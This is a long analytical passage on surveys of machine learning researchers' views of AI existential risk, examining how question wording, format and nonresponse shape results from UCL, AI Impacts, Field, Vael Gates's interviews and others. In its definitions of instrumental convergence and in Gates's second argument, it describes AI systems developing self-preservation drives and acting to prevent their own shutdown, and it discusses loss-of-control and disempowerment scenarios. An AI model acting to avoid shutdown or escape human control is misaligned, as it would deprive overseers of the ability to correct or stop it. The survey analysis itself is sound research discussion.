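The UCL survey shows how much the question format matters. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked, 77% ticked misinformation, but only 8.8% named it in the open question. Similarly, 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, but only 4.0% named privacy. A large majority agreed that they worried about some people suffering more from AI than others, but only 3.8% named inequality. The 3.4% figure for existential risk therefore can't show that researchers are unconcerned about it, any more than the 3.8% figure can for inequality.

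The 3.4% can't be scaled up by the same factor, because the drop from the list to the open question varied by topic. The share naming misinformation fell about ninefold and the share naming data use about sixteenfold. Ticking an item on a list also takes little conviction. But respondents clearly had many worries that they left out when they had to choose one. AI Impacts found the same thing when it asked for ratings in 2023. For each of eleven scenarios, at least a third of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

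A hypothetical group of 100 researchers shows how the UCL and AI Impacts results can both be true. Their probabilities roughly follow the spread of answers to the 2023 outcome question.

| Probability given to extinction | Number of people | Number whose top worry is extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 25 | 0 |
| 1% | 17 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 28 | 1 |
| 25% | 10 | 2 |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%, but only three people (3%) name extinction as their top worry. Of the 58 people who put the chance at 5% or higher, 55 name a different top worry.

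If the 97 people with other top worries had all answered 0%, the median would fall to 0%, but the top-worry share would still be 3%. The UCL result is compatible with almost any median, so it can neither confirm nor refute the 5% that AI Impacts found.

A defender of the UCL reading could reply that extinction would be far worse than misinformation, so anyone who really believed it had a 5% chance of happening ought to put it first. If researchers don't, perhaps they never really believed the 5%. This reply has some force against treating the 5% as a sign of alarm. But it works only if people rank their worries by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size, and few people do. Plenty of people think a nuclear war could happen in their lifetime, yet would name their health or their rent as their biggest worry. People tend to worry about things that are close, already happening, or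 within their power to change.

The two surveys also covered different technology. The AI Impacts outcome question was about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The UCL question was about "AI", and in the summer of 2024 many respondents probably thought of the chatbots and image generators they knew. A researcher could consistently worry about both fake news from the AI of 2024 and extinction from the AI of 2060.

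### What the 3% shows about silence

The UCL result is good evidence against the idea that most researchers are privately preoccupied with extinction. The university team gave respondents a blank box and published no names with the answers, so people who had kept quiet for fear of what colleagues or employers would think could speak up at little risk. About 126 people raised existential risk, or at most about 450 if all the neighboring categories count. Some may have held back even there, but it is hard to believe that a majority did.

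It also suggests an ordinary reason for silence, which is that people who speak up about AI usually speak about whatever worries them most. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 5% chance but worries more about misinformation will write about misinformation, or write nothing. Such a person isn't hiding their view of extinction, and might discuss it frankly if asked.

A researcher who leaves out extinction may still be concerned about AI. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, gives as a main finding that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

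In the title of an essay on the survey, Karanam overstates these results by suggesting that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues more accurately describe what the question measured when they write in their abstract that only 3% "prioritise existential risks".

Outright dismissal was rare in the open answers, where only 1.4% of respondents said that nothing worried them. The 5.1% who complained of hype may include people who think talk of extinction is part of it, but the category also covers inflated claims about what AI can do today. One respondent wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue but about how people use much less intelligent systems. That person had evidently considered the idea and set it aside. Most of the others wrote about misuse, jobs or fake news without mentioning extinction, so their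 answers don't show whether they had ever considered it.

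## The case that most researchers have no settled view

A computer vision researcher who has never considered whether AI could cause human extinction might accept an emailed offer of $50 to answer questions about the future of AI progress. A few pages in, they would have to enter a probability for an "extremely bad" outcome before they could continue. They might remember a headline about Geoffrey Hinton, decide the chance is small but not zero, type 5, and forget the number by the next morning.

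The third interpretation of the surveys is that most quiet researchers have no settled view about AI catastrophe. If so, we would expect many researchers to know little about the arguments and to change their opinions easily once they hear them.

### What researchers know about AI safety

Field measured knowledge directly by asking 111 people how well they knew eight terms. Field wrote to NeurIPS authors, about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project. Respondents needed either graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience.

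Of those who stated their job, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% worked on AI safety and 8.1% did something else. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which is consistent with only 87 people getting past a reading task into the last third of the survey. The safety group therefore seems to have had just eight people.

Four of the terms came from AI safety:

- The AI alignment problem is the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably.
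- Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge of them.
- Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. A system that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess would both have a reason to avoid shutdown, since neither can succeed while switched off.
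- Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

The table gives the results. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the two that Field reports.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
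| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the case for catastrophic risk, but 63% of Field's respondents did not claim to know even a little about it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, whereas the detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well and at least 37% had heard of it.

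Researchers can know an idea without knowing the term for it. The other four terms came from ordinary machine learning, yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Many of them must use it every day without knowing its name. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about that term, so at least roughly one respondent in seven must have accepted something like the idea without knowing what it is called.

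### Agreeing that researchers should be concerned

About 77% of Field's respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the highest agreement for any of the nine statements they rated. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that AI researchers take catastrophe seriously.

Although 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

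These pairs of answers can be consistent, since a researcher could think that journalists exaggerate a risk that specialists should still study. But the overlap suggests that the 77% includes many people with no strong opinion. Agreeing that professionals should be concerned about catastrophes is easy, and disagreeing sounds irresponsible.

### Field's two outlooks

Field describes two outlooks among the respondents. Those with the "AI as controllable tool" outlook tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner and know less about AI safety. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" outlook expect advanced AI to develop its own drives, put more weight on safety research, and know more safety terms.

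If respondents divided into two camps, that would count against the third reading, because people in a camp have a settled view. Field's evidence is that people who agree with certain statements tend to agree with certain others. The same correlations would appear if researchers were spread along a continuous scale, with most of them in the middle. Several averages do lie near the middle of the 1 to 5 agreement scale, including 3.06 for the statement that future AI will be a tool without goals and 3.13 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Two equal camps could also produce averages like these, so Field's results don't show how many people belong to either camp.

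### Whether the least familiar are the least concerned

Field's best-known finding is that the respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

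The link is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so knowledge statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. The percentages also rest on few people. If 23% of the sample knew scalable oversight, the 15% of that group who thought we could always turn off an AI were about four respondents.

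The safety researchers could account for the whole correlation. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. If the safety researchers also knew instrumental convergence well, they would be about 1.9 standard deviations above everyone else in knowledge of it. A group that makes up 9% of the sample and differs this much on both questions would produce a correlation of about −(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.9), or −0.23, even if knowledge made no difference among the other 91%.

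We would expect people who work on AI safety to know its vocabulary and worry about AI. To learn about quiet researchers, we need to know whether familiarity and concern also go together among everyone else. We can't check this because Field does not appear to report the correlation without the safety researchers.

Ignorance could also explain why some people are worried about AI risk, and many researchers evidently think it does. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely".

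### How much thought respondents had given the subject

The AI Impacts question on prior thought is a more direct way to look for people without a settled view. As Grace lists them, its five options each came with an example:

- Very little: "I can't remember thinking about this."
- A little: "It has come up in conversation a few times"
- A moderate amount: "I read something about it now and again"
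- A lot: "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic"
- A great deal: "This has been a particular interest of mine"

Grace and colleagues count 621 people who chose one of the bottom two options and 1,113 who chose one of the top two. If about 2,700 people answered, as they did for the outcome question, those groups make up roughly 23% and 41% of respondents, with 36% in the middle. Since 10.3% chose "a great deal", about 31% chose "a lot".

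About 59% of respondents chose an option below "a lot", which is the lowest option that mentions having views of one's own. If everyone who chose "a great deal" spoke publicly about AI risk, about two thirds of the remaining, quiet respondents would have chosen an option below "a lot". These are the best figures supporting the claim that most researchers have no settled view.

This evidence still doesn't show that most researchers have no settled view. Someone who reads about the subject now and again may well have an opinion, and only about 23% of respondents had given it little or no thought. If respondents answered accurately, between a quarter and three fifths have no settled view. But the question was about social impacts in general, so a respondent who had thought a lot about mass unemployment could truthfully choose "a lot" without ever having considered extinction.

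On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% both among people who had thought little and in the whole sample. On the outcome question, both groups gave a median of 5% for "extremely bad". The median for "extremely good" was 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought little.

Grace and colleagues also give figures that seem to show a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought more putting over 10% on "extremely bad", compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% can't be right if that group's median was 5%, because at least half of the group would have answered 5% or less. It is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave 10% or more, so the medians are a safer guide.

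Grace uses the answers from people who had thought little about the subject as evidence against nonresponse bias, but they also support the third reading. If these people also arrive at 5%, that answer is poor evidence of a long-held private fear. It may be what an educated person writes who has heard that some experts are alarmed and has no strong reason to agree or disagree.

But these answers count against one version of the third reading, in which the survey numbers are meaningless because people made them up. People who had thought enough to form their own views did not give lower numbers, and their thinking did not lead the typical one to conclude that the risk is negligible.

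### Whether the two surveys conflict

Field found that the people who knew least were the least concerned, while AI Impacts found that people who had thought little gave the same median probability as the whole sample. These results are probably consistent, though they appear to conflict.

Field asked whether respondents knew certain terms, while AI Impacts asked how much time they had spent thinking about the subject. An economist of automation could think about smarter-than-human machines for years without coming across the term "instrumental convergence", and a doctoral student could learn the term in one lecture and never think about it again. The surveys also measured concern differently. Field asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and the answer depends partly on how alarming a respondent thinks the public debate is. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might say it is overstated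 because they have heard Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99%.

The results also point in the same direction. The median was 9% among people who had thought more. Because people favor round numbers, nearly half of this group probably gave 10% or more, and most of the rest probably gave 5% or less. A modest difference in how many people chose 10% over 5% could produce the whole gap between this group and people who had thought less. Both surveys are therefore compatible with a weak association between familiarity and concern among ordinary researchers, plus a small group of specialists who are very familiar and very concerned.

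### Whether learning the arguments raises concern

A weak association could arise because the arguments are persuasive, so that researchers who meet them become more worried. It could also arise because worried researchers seek out the arguments, a possibility Grace and colleagues raise about their own results. A third factor could also lead to both the worry and the exposure to the arguments, such as a belief that AGI will arrive soon, which gives a researcher reason to worry and to read about AI safety. A single survey can't separate these explanations, so we need to see whether people's views change when they hear the arguments.

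Field ran a small experiment of this kind, in which each respondent rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were a piece on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

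Concern rose slightly after respondents read the passages, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that respondents hold worldviews that are difficult to change. If that were right, it would count against the third reading, since people without a settled view should be easy to persuade.

The experiment was too small and too brief to show much, and it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 87 participants were divided among four passages, about 22 to each, and spent less than five minutes reading. They also gave their second ratings shortly after their first, when many people would repeat an answer just to be consistent.

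*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who heard the arguments at greater length. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the general extinction question from AI Impacts before and after the event, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number.

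About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The table groups people by how much they said they had heard about the topic before that day and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
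| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Most of the people new to the subject changed their answers after an hour, while eight of the ten self-described experts kept theirs. This fits the idea that newcomers hold their opinions loosely and people who know the subject well have settled ones. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience.

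The study is much weaker evidence about machine learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers in any field, and 13 were retired. People who go to a talk with that title are unusual, as their median estimate of about 50% before the talk shows. The study had no comparison group, and some attendees may have given higher numbers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker. The speaker, Soares, also co-wrote the study.

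Before the event, attendees' familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to their estimates. This doesn't refute Field's finding, because the attendees who were unfamiliar with AI risk were probably much more worried about it than unfamiliar people elsewhere. Someone who knows little about AI risk has no obvious reason to spend an evening on it unless they are already worried.

### How researchers responded in conversation

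The most useful evidence comes from long conversations with machine learning researchers who had not sought out the topic. For the project *Interviews*, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, mostly for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and others recommended the remaining five. About 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

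Gates presented the researchers with two arguments and asked what they thought. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximize profit without exploiting anyone, although nobody knows how to translate such wishes into something a machine can optimize. The second, essentially instrumental convergence, was that such a system would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting it down.

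Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 40 never did. For the second argument, the numbers were 55 and 36. Those who objected often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch failures, or that nobody would design a system's goals so badly. Some of these objections may have been long-held opinions and others the first reply that came to mind.

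Many researchers took both sides. At some point in the conversation, 58 people called the first argument invalid, but only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 said both within an hour. At least 15 did the same with the second argument, and nine said both that AGI would happen and that it wouldn't. This comes close to directly observing people work out a view as they speak, although some may have meant that an argument was partly right. The counts are rough because one person assigned most of the transcript labels and nobody systematically checked them.

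Prior familiarity with alignment made only a modest difference. Among people who had never heard of it, 30, or just over half, accepted the first argument once somebody explained it, compared with nearly two thirds of those who had. A large minority of the unfamiliar group still rejected the argument. Explaining the case for catastrophic risk to every quiet researcher would therefore probably produce many more believers, but also many more skeptics who have thought the argument through.

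Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Settled opinions should not change so often after one conversation. But the researchers only answered yes or no, so we don't know whether they became more worried. Among those who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, and the share was higher among those who hadn't, so some had perhaps become clearer about why they disagreed.

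How researchers respond may also depend on who makes the argument and how. In a later pilot study with the machine learning researcher Collin Burns, Gates showed 28 randomly selected conference authors several introductory readings on AI safety. Participants preferred technical pieces written for a machine learning audience to philosophical ones. A researcher who has seen only the philosophical version, or a newspaper summary of it, might be counted in a survey as familiar with the arguments and still change their mind after reading a better version.

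The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, when a researcher could easily avoid the subject. By October 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had already thought about it, extinction risk from AI had been in the news for months. Researchers have had many more chances to form an opinion since. The share with no settled view has probably fallen, but neither Gates nor AI Impacts appears to have published results from asking these questions again.

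## How much the wording of the question changes the answer

If many researchers have no settled view, small changes to a question should change their answers, because people who make up a number on the spot take hints from the questionnaire. Researchers could answer the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) without a settled view, since AI Impacts warns them on the first page that many of the questions involve "substantial uncertainties" and asks for their "current best guesses".

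### The outcome question beside the extinction questions

The table compares the outcome question with the general extinction question, feature by feature. The last column shows which question a consistent person should give the higher answer to, judging by that feature alone.

| Feature | Outcome question | General extinction question | Higher answers expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption | High-level machine intelligence will exist at some point | None | Outcome question |
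| Cause | High-level machine intelligence | Any "future AI advances" | Extinction question |
| Result | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Outcome question |
| Form of answer | Five numbers that add up to 100% | One number | Neither |
| Place in the 2023 survey | Near the start | At the end | Neither |

On balance, the outcome question should draw higher answers. The only difference that should raise answers to the other question is its phrase "future AI advances", which includes weaker systems, such as one that helps terrorists design a virus.

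In 2023 the order reversed. Both medians were 5%, but the general extinction question had a higher mean (16.2% against 9%) and a larger share of answers at 10% or more (47% against 38%). AI Impacts randomly chose who saw that question, so a difference in who answered can't explain the gap.

The five boxes are a likely reason for the difference. Someone with no idea how probable extinction is may write 50 in a single blank, but few people would give half of their hundred points to the worst outcome with four other boxes to fill. The order of the questions may also matter, since people reached the extinction question after thinking about AI for 15 minutes. Neither explanation is certain, because the means were less than two points apart in 2022, though far fewer people answered that year.

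Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who declined to take the survey, told Scientific American that some questions require people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. If that assumption were inflating the results, AI Impacts' questions that omit it should get lower answers. The extinction questions omit it, and their answers were at least as high as those to the questions that include it.

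### A narrower question with a higher answer

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the question about human extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for the question about human extinction from AI in general. The estimate for losing control was higher even though that is only one way AI could cause extinction. Criminals or governments could also use AI they control to kill everyone.

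Grace (2022) called this result weird and suggested it might have arisen because different people saw each version and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 figures fit this explanation well. 47% of the people who saw the general version gave 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who saw the control version. If another three or four in every hundred people had answered 10% instead of 5% on the general version, both medians would have been 10%.

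This explains why the gap between the medians looks so large, but not why it runs in an unexpected direction. Means don't jump between clusters of answers as medians can, and they were also higher for the control version, by about five percentage points in 2022 and three in 2023. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a guess consistent with how widely they varied, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in 2023 in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably did raise the answers.

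One possible reason is that the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives people a specific scenario to picture. Psychologists have often found that people rate a specific story as more likely than the broader category that contains it. A hurried respondent could also easily misread the question as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", and the answer to that should be higher. Grace says the team tested its questions by having people talk through their answers aloud, which should catch some misreadings but not all.

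### 2047 or 2116

The extinction questions differ by a few words, which changes the share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more by a few percentage points. AI Impacts found a far larger gap between the answers to two questions about when machines will overtake people.

One question is about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The other is about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents in each survey put full automation more than sixty years later. The dates below are the years by which the combined forecast gives an even chance of reaching each milestone.

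| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They note that it is a framing effect if "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation" refer to the same event, though some respondents may have thought of a job as more than the tasks in it. They also point to differences in what preceded each question. Only people asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

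That exercise could easily have pushed the date back. Respondents most often suggested computing and mathematical jobs as the last occupation, followed by jobs in science, so many had probably just imagined a machine replacing someone like themselves.

The team also estimated a date in a third way, by asking people how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it and extending that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and 93 for full automation. AI researchers should know more about the pace of AI than about human extinction, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of almost five depending on how they were obtained. Framing effects on the extinction questions need not be as large, though, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a date has no upper limit.

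### The same curve from two directions

AI Impacts also asked the same questions about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents write how many years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they write the chance that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the last period is 40 years instead of 50 because of an old mistake that the team kept for consistency.

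Researchers predict later dates for high-level machine intelligence when they fill in probabilities for given numbers of years than when they fill in years for given probabilities. The two formats should agree, since a researcher who sees an even chance within 20 years should write 20 in the box for 50%, or 50% in the box for 20 years. In 2023, the even-chance date was 17 years away for people who filled in years and 34 years away for people who filled in probabilities. In 2022, the figures were 29 and 46 years. In 2016, Grace and colleagues saw the effect in every prediction question they asked and in their pilot studies. They average the two formats, so the 2023 survey's published date of 2047 falls between roughly 2040 and 2057.

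Neither format contains a loaded word or mentions risk, and the respondents work with probabilities in their jobs. Yet about 200 of the 2,752 people who answered the 2023 questions about milestones said a milestone was less likely to be reached by a later year than by an earlier one. Those answers are inconsistent, since an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043.

In the questions about dates, respondents who had to give probabilities made more cautious forecasts than those who had to give years. This doesn't support the usual assumption among critics that the format of the extinction questions makes the answers too high. If AI Impacts had asked for the year by which extinction has a 10% chance of having happened, the answers might have implied a higher risk than the ones it got. Some changes in wording have no effect. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of its respondents an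 extra example of AI safety research, about bias, and their opinion of how much society should prioritize such research was the same as everyone else's.

### Rare events and "1 in X"

The largest effect of question format in this area comes from a survey of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated threats to humanity, and it also asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, describes the graduates as largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the findings.

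The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the team gave ten examples of events with known probabilities to people from the same sample and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
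| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

For AI, the second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. If researchers reacted the same way, the well-known 5% would be useless as a measure of what they believe.

Because the team introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, nobody can tell which of them lowered the estimates. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant suspected the examples, especially because several were so improbable. Another suspected the format, since people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. A third proposed testing them separately by giving one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as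 odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Nobody seems to have tried the format on machine learning researchers either. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the experts in the tournament because most of them already had considered views. That reason applies less well to quiet researchers, many of whom don't claim to have views of their own. Their mathematical training should help, though it didn't prevent the effect on dates.

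The lower numbers are not obviously closer to what the graduates believed. Taken literally, those numbers mean the graduates thought AI was a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 than lightning is to kill a given person. It is hard to see why a typical graduate would be so sure. The examples probably lowered the answers, much as an empty percentage box may raise them.

Research on how people read risks doesn't clearly favor percentages or frequencies. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" can be more useful for chances below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. But people easily misread a list of "1 in X" risks, because a larger X can look like a larger risk. These findings are about reading someone else's figures, and coming up with one's own may be even harder.

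A simpler comparison also suggests that the public's percentages are unreliable. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, cites its earlier finding that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. But *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that when the organization had previously offered words instead of numbers, an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". If 66% would choose those words and half would give 15% or more, at least 16% would do both. The two surveys went to different people and may not have covered the same period, so this overlap is rough. Still, some people probably give 15% or more to something they would call not at all likely.

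About 570 people gave different estimates of existential risk depending on whether they answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary.

### Whether 5% could mean almost nothing

Grace doubts that the experiment by Karger and colleagues undermines the AI Impacts results. One reason she gives is that people who think the probability is tiny would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%.

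Respondents knew that they could write 0. Grace reported in 2022 that 25% of them put exactly 0% on an "extremely bad" outcome. People who held a tiny probability could therefore round it down to 0, and many seem to have done so. But the critics are concerned with people who have no specific probability in mind. One participant in the institute's discussion describes people who want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and who pick whatever number sounds small in the format they are given. On a scale from 0 to 100, they write 5 because it sounds small. Grace's argument about rounding doesn't apply to them, and the American surveys suggest that such people are common among the public.

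Grace's strongest reply is that the many respondents who answered 10% or 50% can't all have meant a negligible chance, since someone looking for a number that sounds tiny would not choose 20%.

The drop in the graduates' median does not contradict this reply. A median of 2% means that at least half of them gave 2% or less. If those people all switched to something like 1 in 30 million, the median would fall by nearly six orders of magnitude even if everyone else, including those who wrote 20%, kept their original answer. We can't tell from the published medians whether that happened.

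The remaining replies are weaker. Grace says that researchers have observed the effect only once and that it is extreme and surprising. That is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a 600,000-fold difference in a study of 912 people. Grace adds that if seeing rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines should give lower numbers, and they don't. But worried people may be more likely to think about the subject, which could hide any reduction. People can also think about AI for years without comparing its risk with that of rare events such as lightning strikes.

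### What "extremely bad" covers

Respondents can also give the same number but mean different things by it. Grace added extinction questions to the 2022 survey because, in retrospect, it seemed unclear how bad an outcome the outcome question described. Respondents gave answers at least as high to the new questions, and Grace concluded that they had not simply been exaggerating lesser disasters.

That inference is sound but limited, because "disempowerment" is also a broad term. Read strictly, it means that humanity survives but can never again decide its own future. A looser reading might require only that machines make most decisions, or that most people have no economic power because nobody needs their work. A researcher who expects people to hand over one decision after another could give disempowerment a 30% chance and extinction almost none. Grace acknowledges that the two words may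 bring different causes to mind.

AI Impacts did not ask about literal extinction on its own. The Forecasting Research Institute did in its tournament, where the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%. That is a little below the AI Impacts medians, as one would expect for a narrower event, but the experts were few and had volunteered for a long exercise.

Disempowerment, read strictly, is close enough to extinction to count when asking whether quiet researchers expect a catastrophe on that scale. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for headlines about AI wiping out humanity, which report both outcomes as everyone dying.

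### Tim van Erven's objection

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey promotes "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, or what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He also thinks people use such vague ideas to distract from urgent existing problems. Grace replied that it is important to find out whether most researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey.

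AI Impacts supplies each of the missing details in at least one question, and none of them made the answers fall sharply. The median was 5% for the outcome question, which defines what the machines can do; 5% for the century version, which sets a deadline; and 10% for the control version, which outlines a cause.

This is evidence against one natural reading of van Erven's complaint, that researchers give high numbers only because the question is vague. A full causal story might still produce different answers. Each added step should lower the probability that a careful reasoner gives, but answers to the version about control suggest that naming a concrete cause can raise the number people give.

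Van Erven's objection is stronger if it means that such answers aren't considered judgments. A respondent with no particular chain of events in mind can't have estimated how likely its steps are. The answer then reflects how dangerous advanced AI seems to them in general, which is informative about their attitude but far from a risk assessment.

### What holds up under every wording

Since 2016, machine learning researchers' median estimate for the worst outcomes has stayed between 2% and 10% on every question that asked for a percentage. The exact figure depends too much on the question's wording to be reliable.

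High answers are more robust. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question. Even if the critics are right about everyone else, and each person who answered below 10% thought the chance was negligible, more than a third of respondents would remain. Nobody has shown that a new format would lead people who wrote 10%, 20% or 50% to give negligible answers too.

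The NLP Community Metasurvey gives a similar figure, though it asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement, not for a percentage. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed with its statement about a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war. The 36% therefore can't be a result of making people put a number on the risk.

The claim that most researchers see a substantial risk is less secure, because it depends on the fifth of respondents who gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% but less than a 10% chance. Taken literally, their answers mean that 58% of all respondents thought the outcome at least 5% likely. But if they just picked a small number to mean "very unlikely", then a majority of respondents, 62%, thought it very unlikely.

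## Whether the people who did not answer think differently

These shares describe only the people who answered. About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues reached in October 2023 answered no questions. If those people worry less than the respondents, the AI Impacts figures overstate concern in the field.

The 85% who did not answer matter even more when the question is what quiet researchers believe. Someone who dislikes giving opinions outside their specialty will probably not sign an open letter, and may not fill in a survey about the future of AI either, so the survey could easily have missed the quietest people in the field.

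### How AI Impacts recruited people

The team wrote to every author individually instead of posting a link to share. People tend to pass such links to those they expect to be interested, who may have stronger opinions than the rest of the field.

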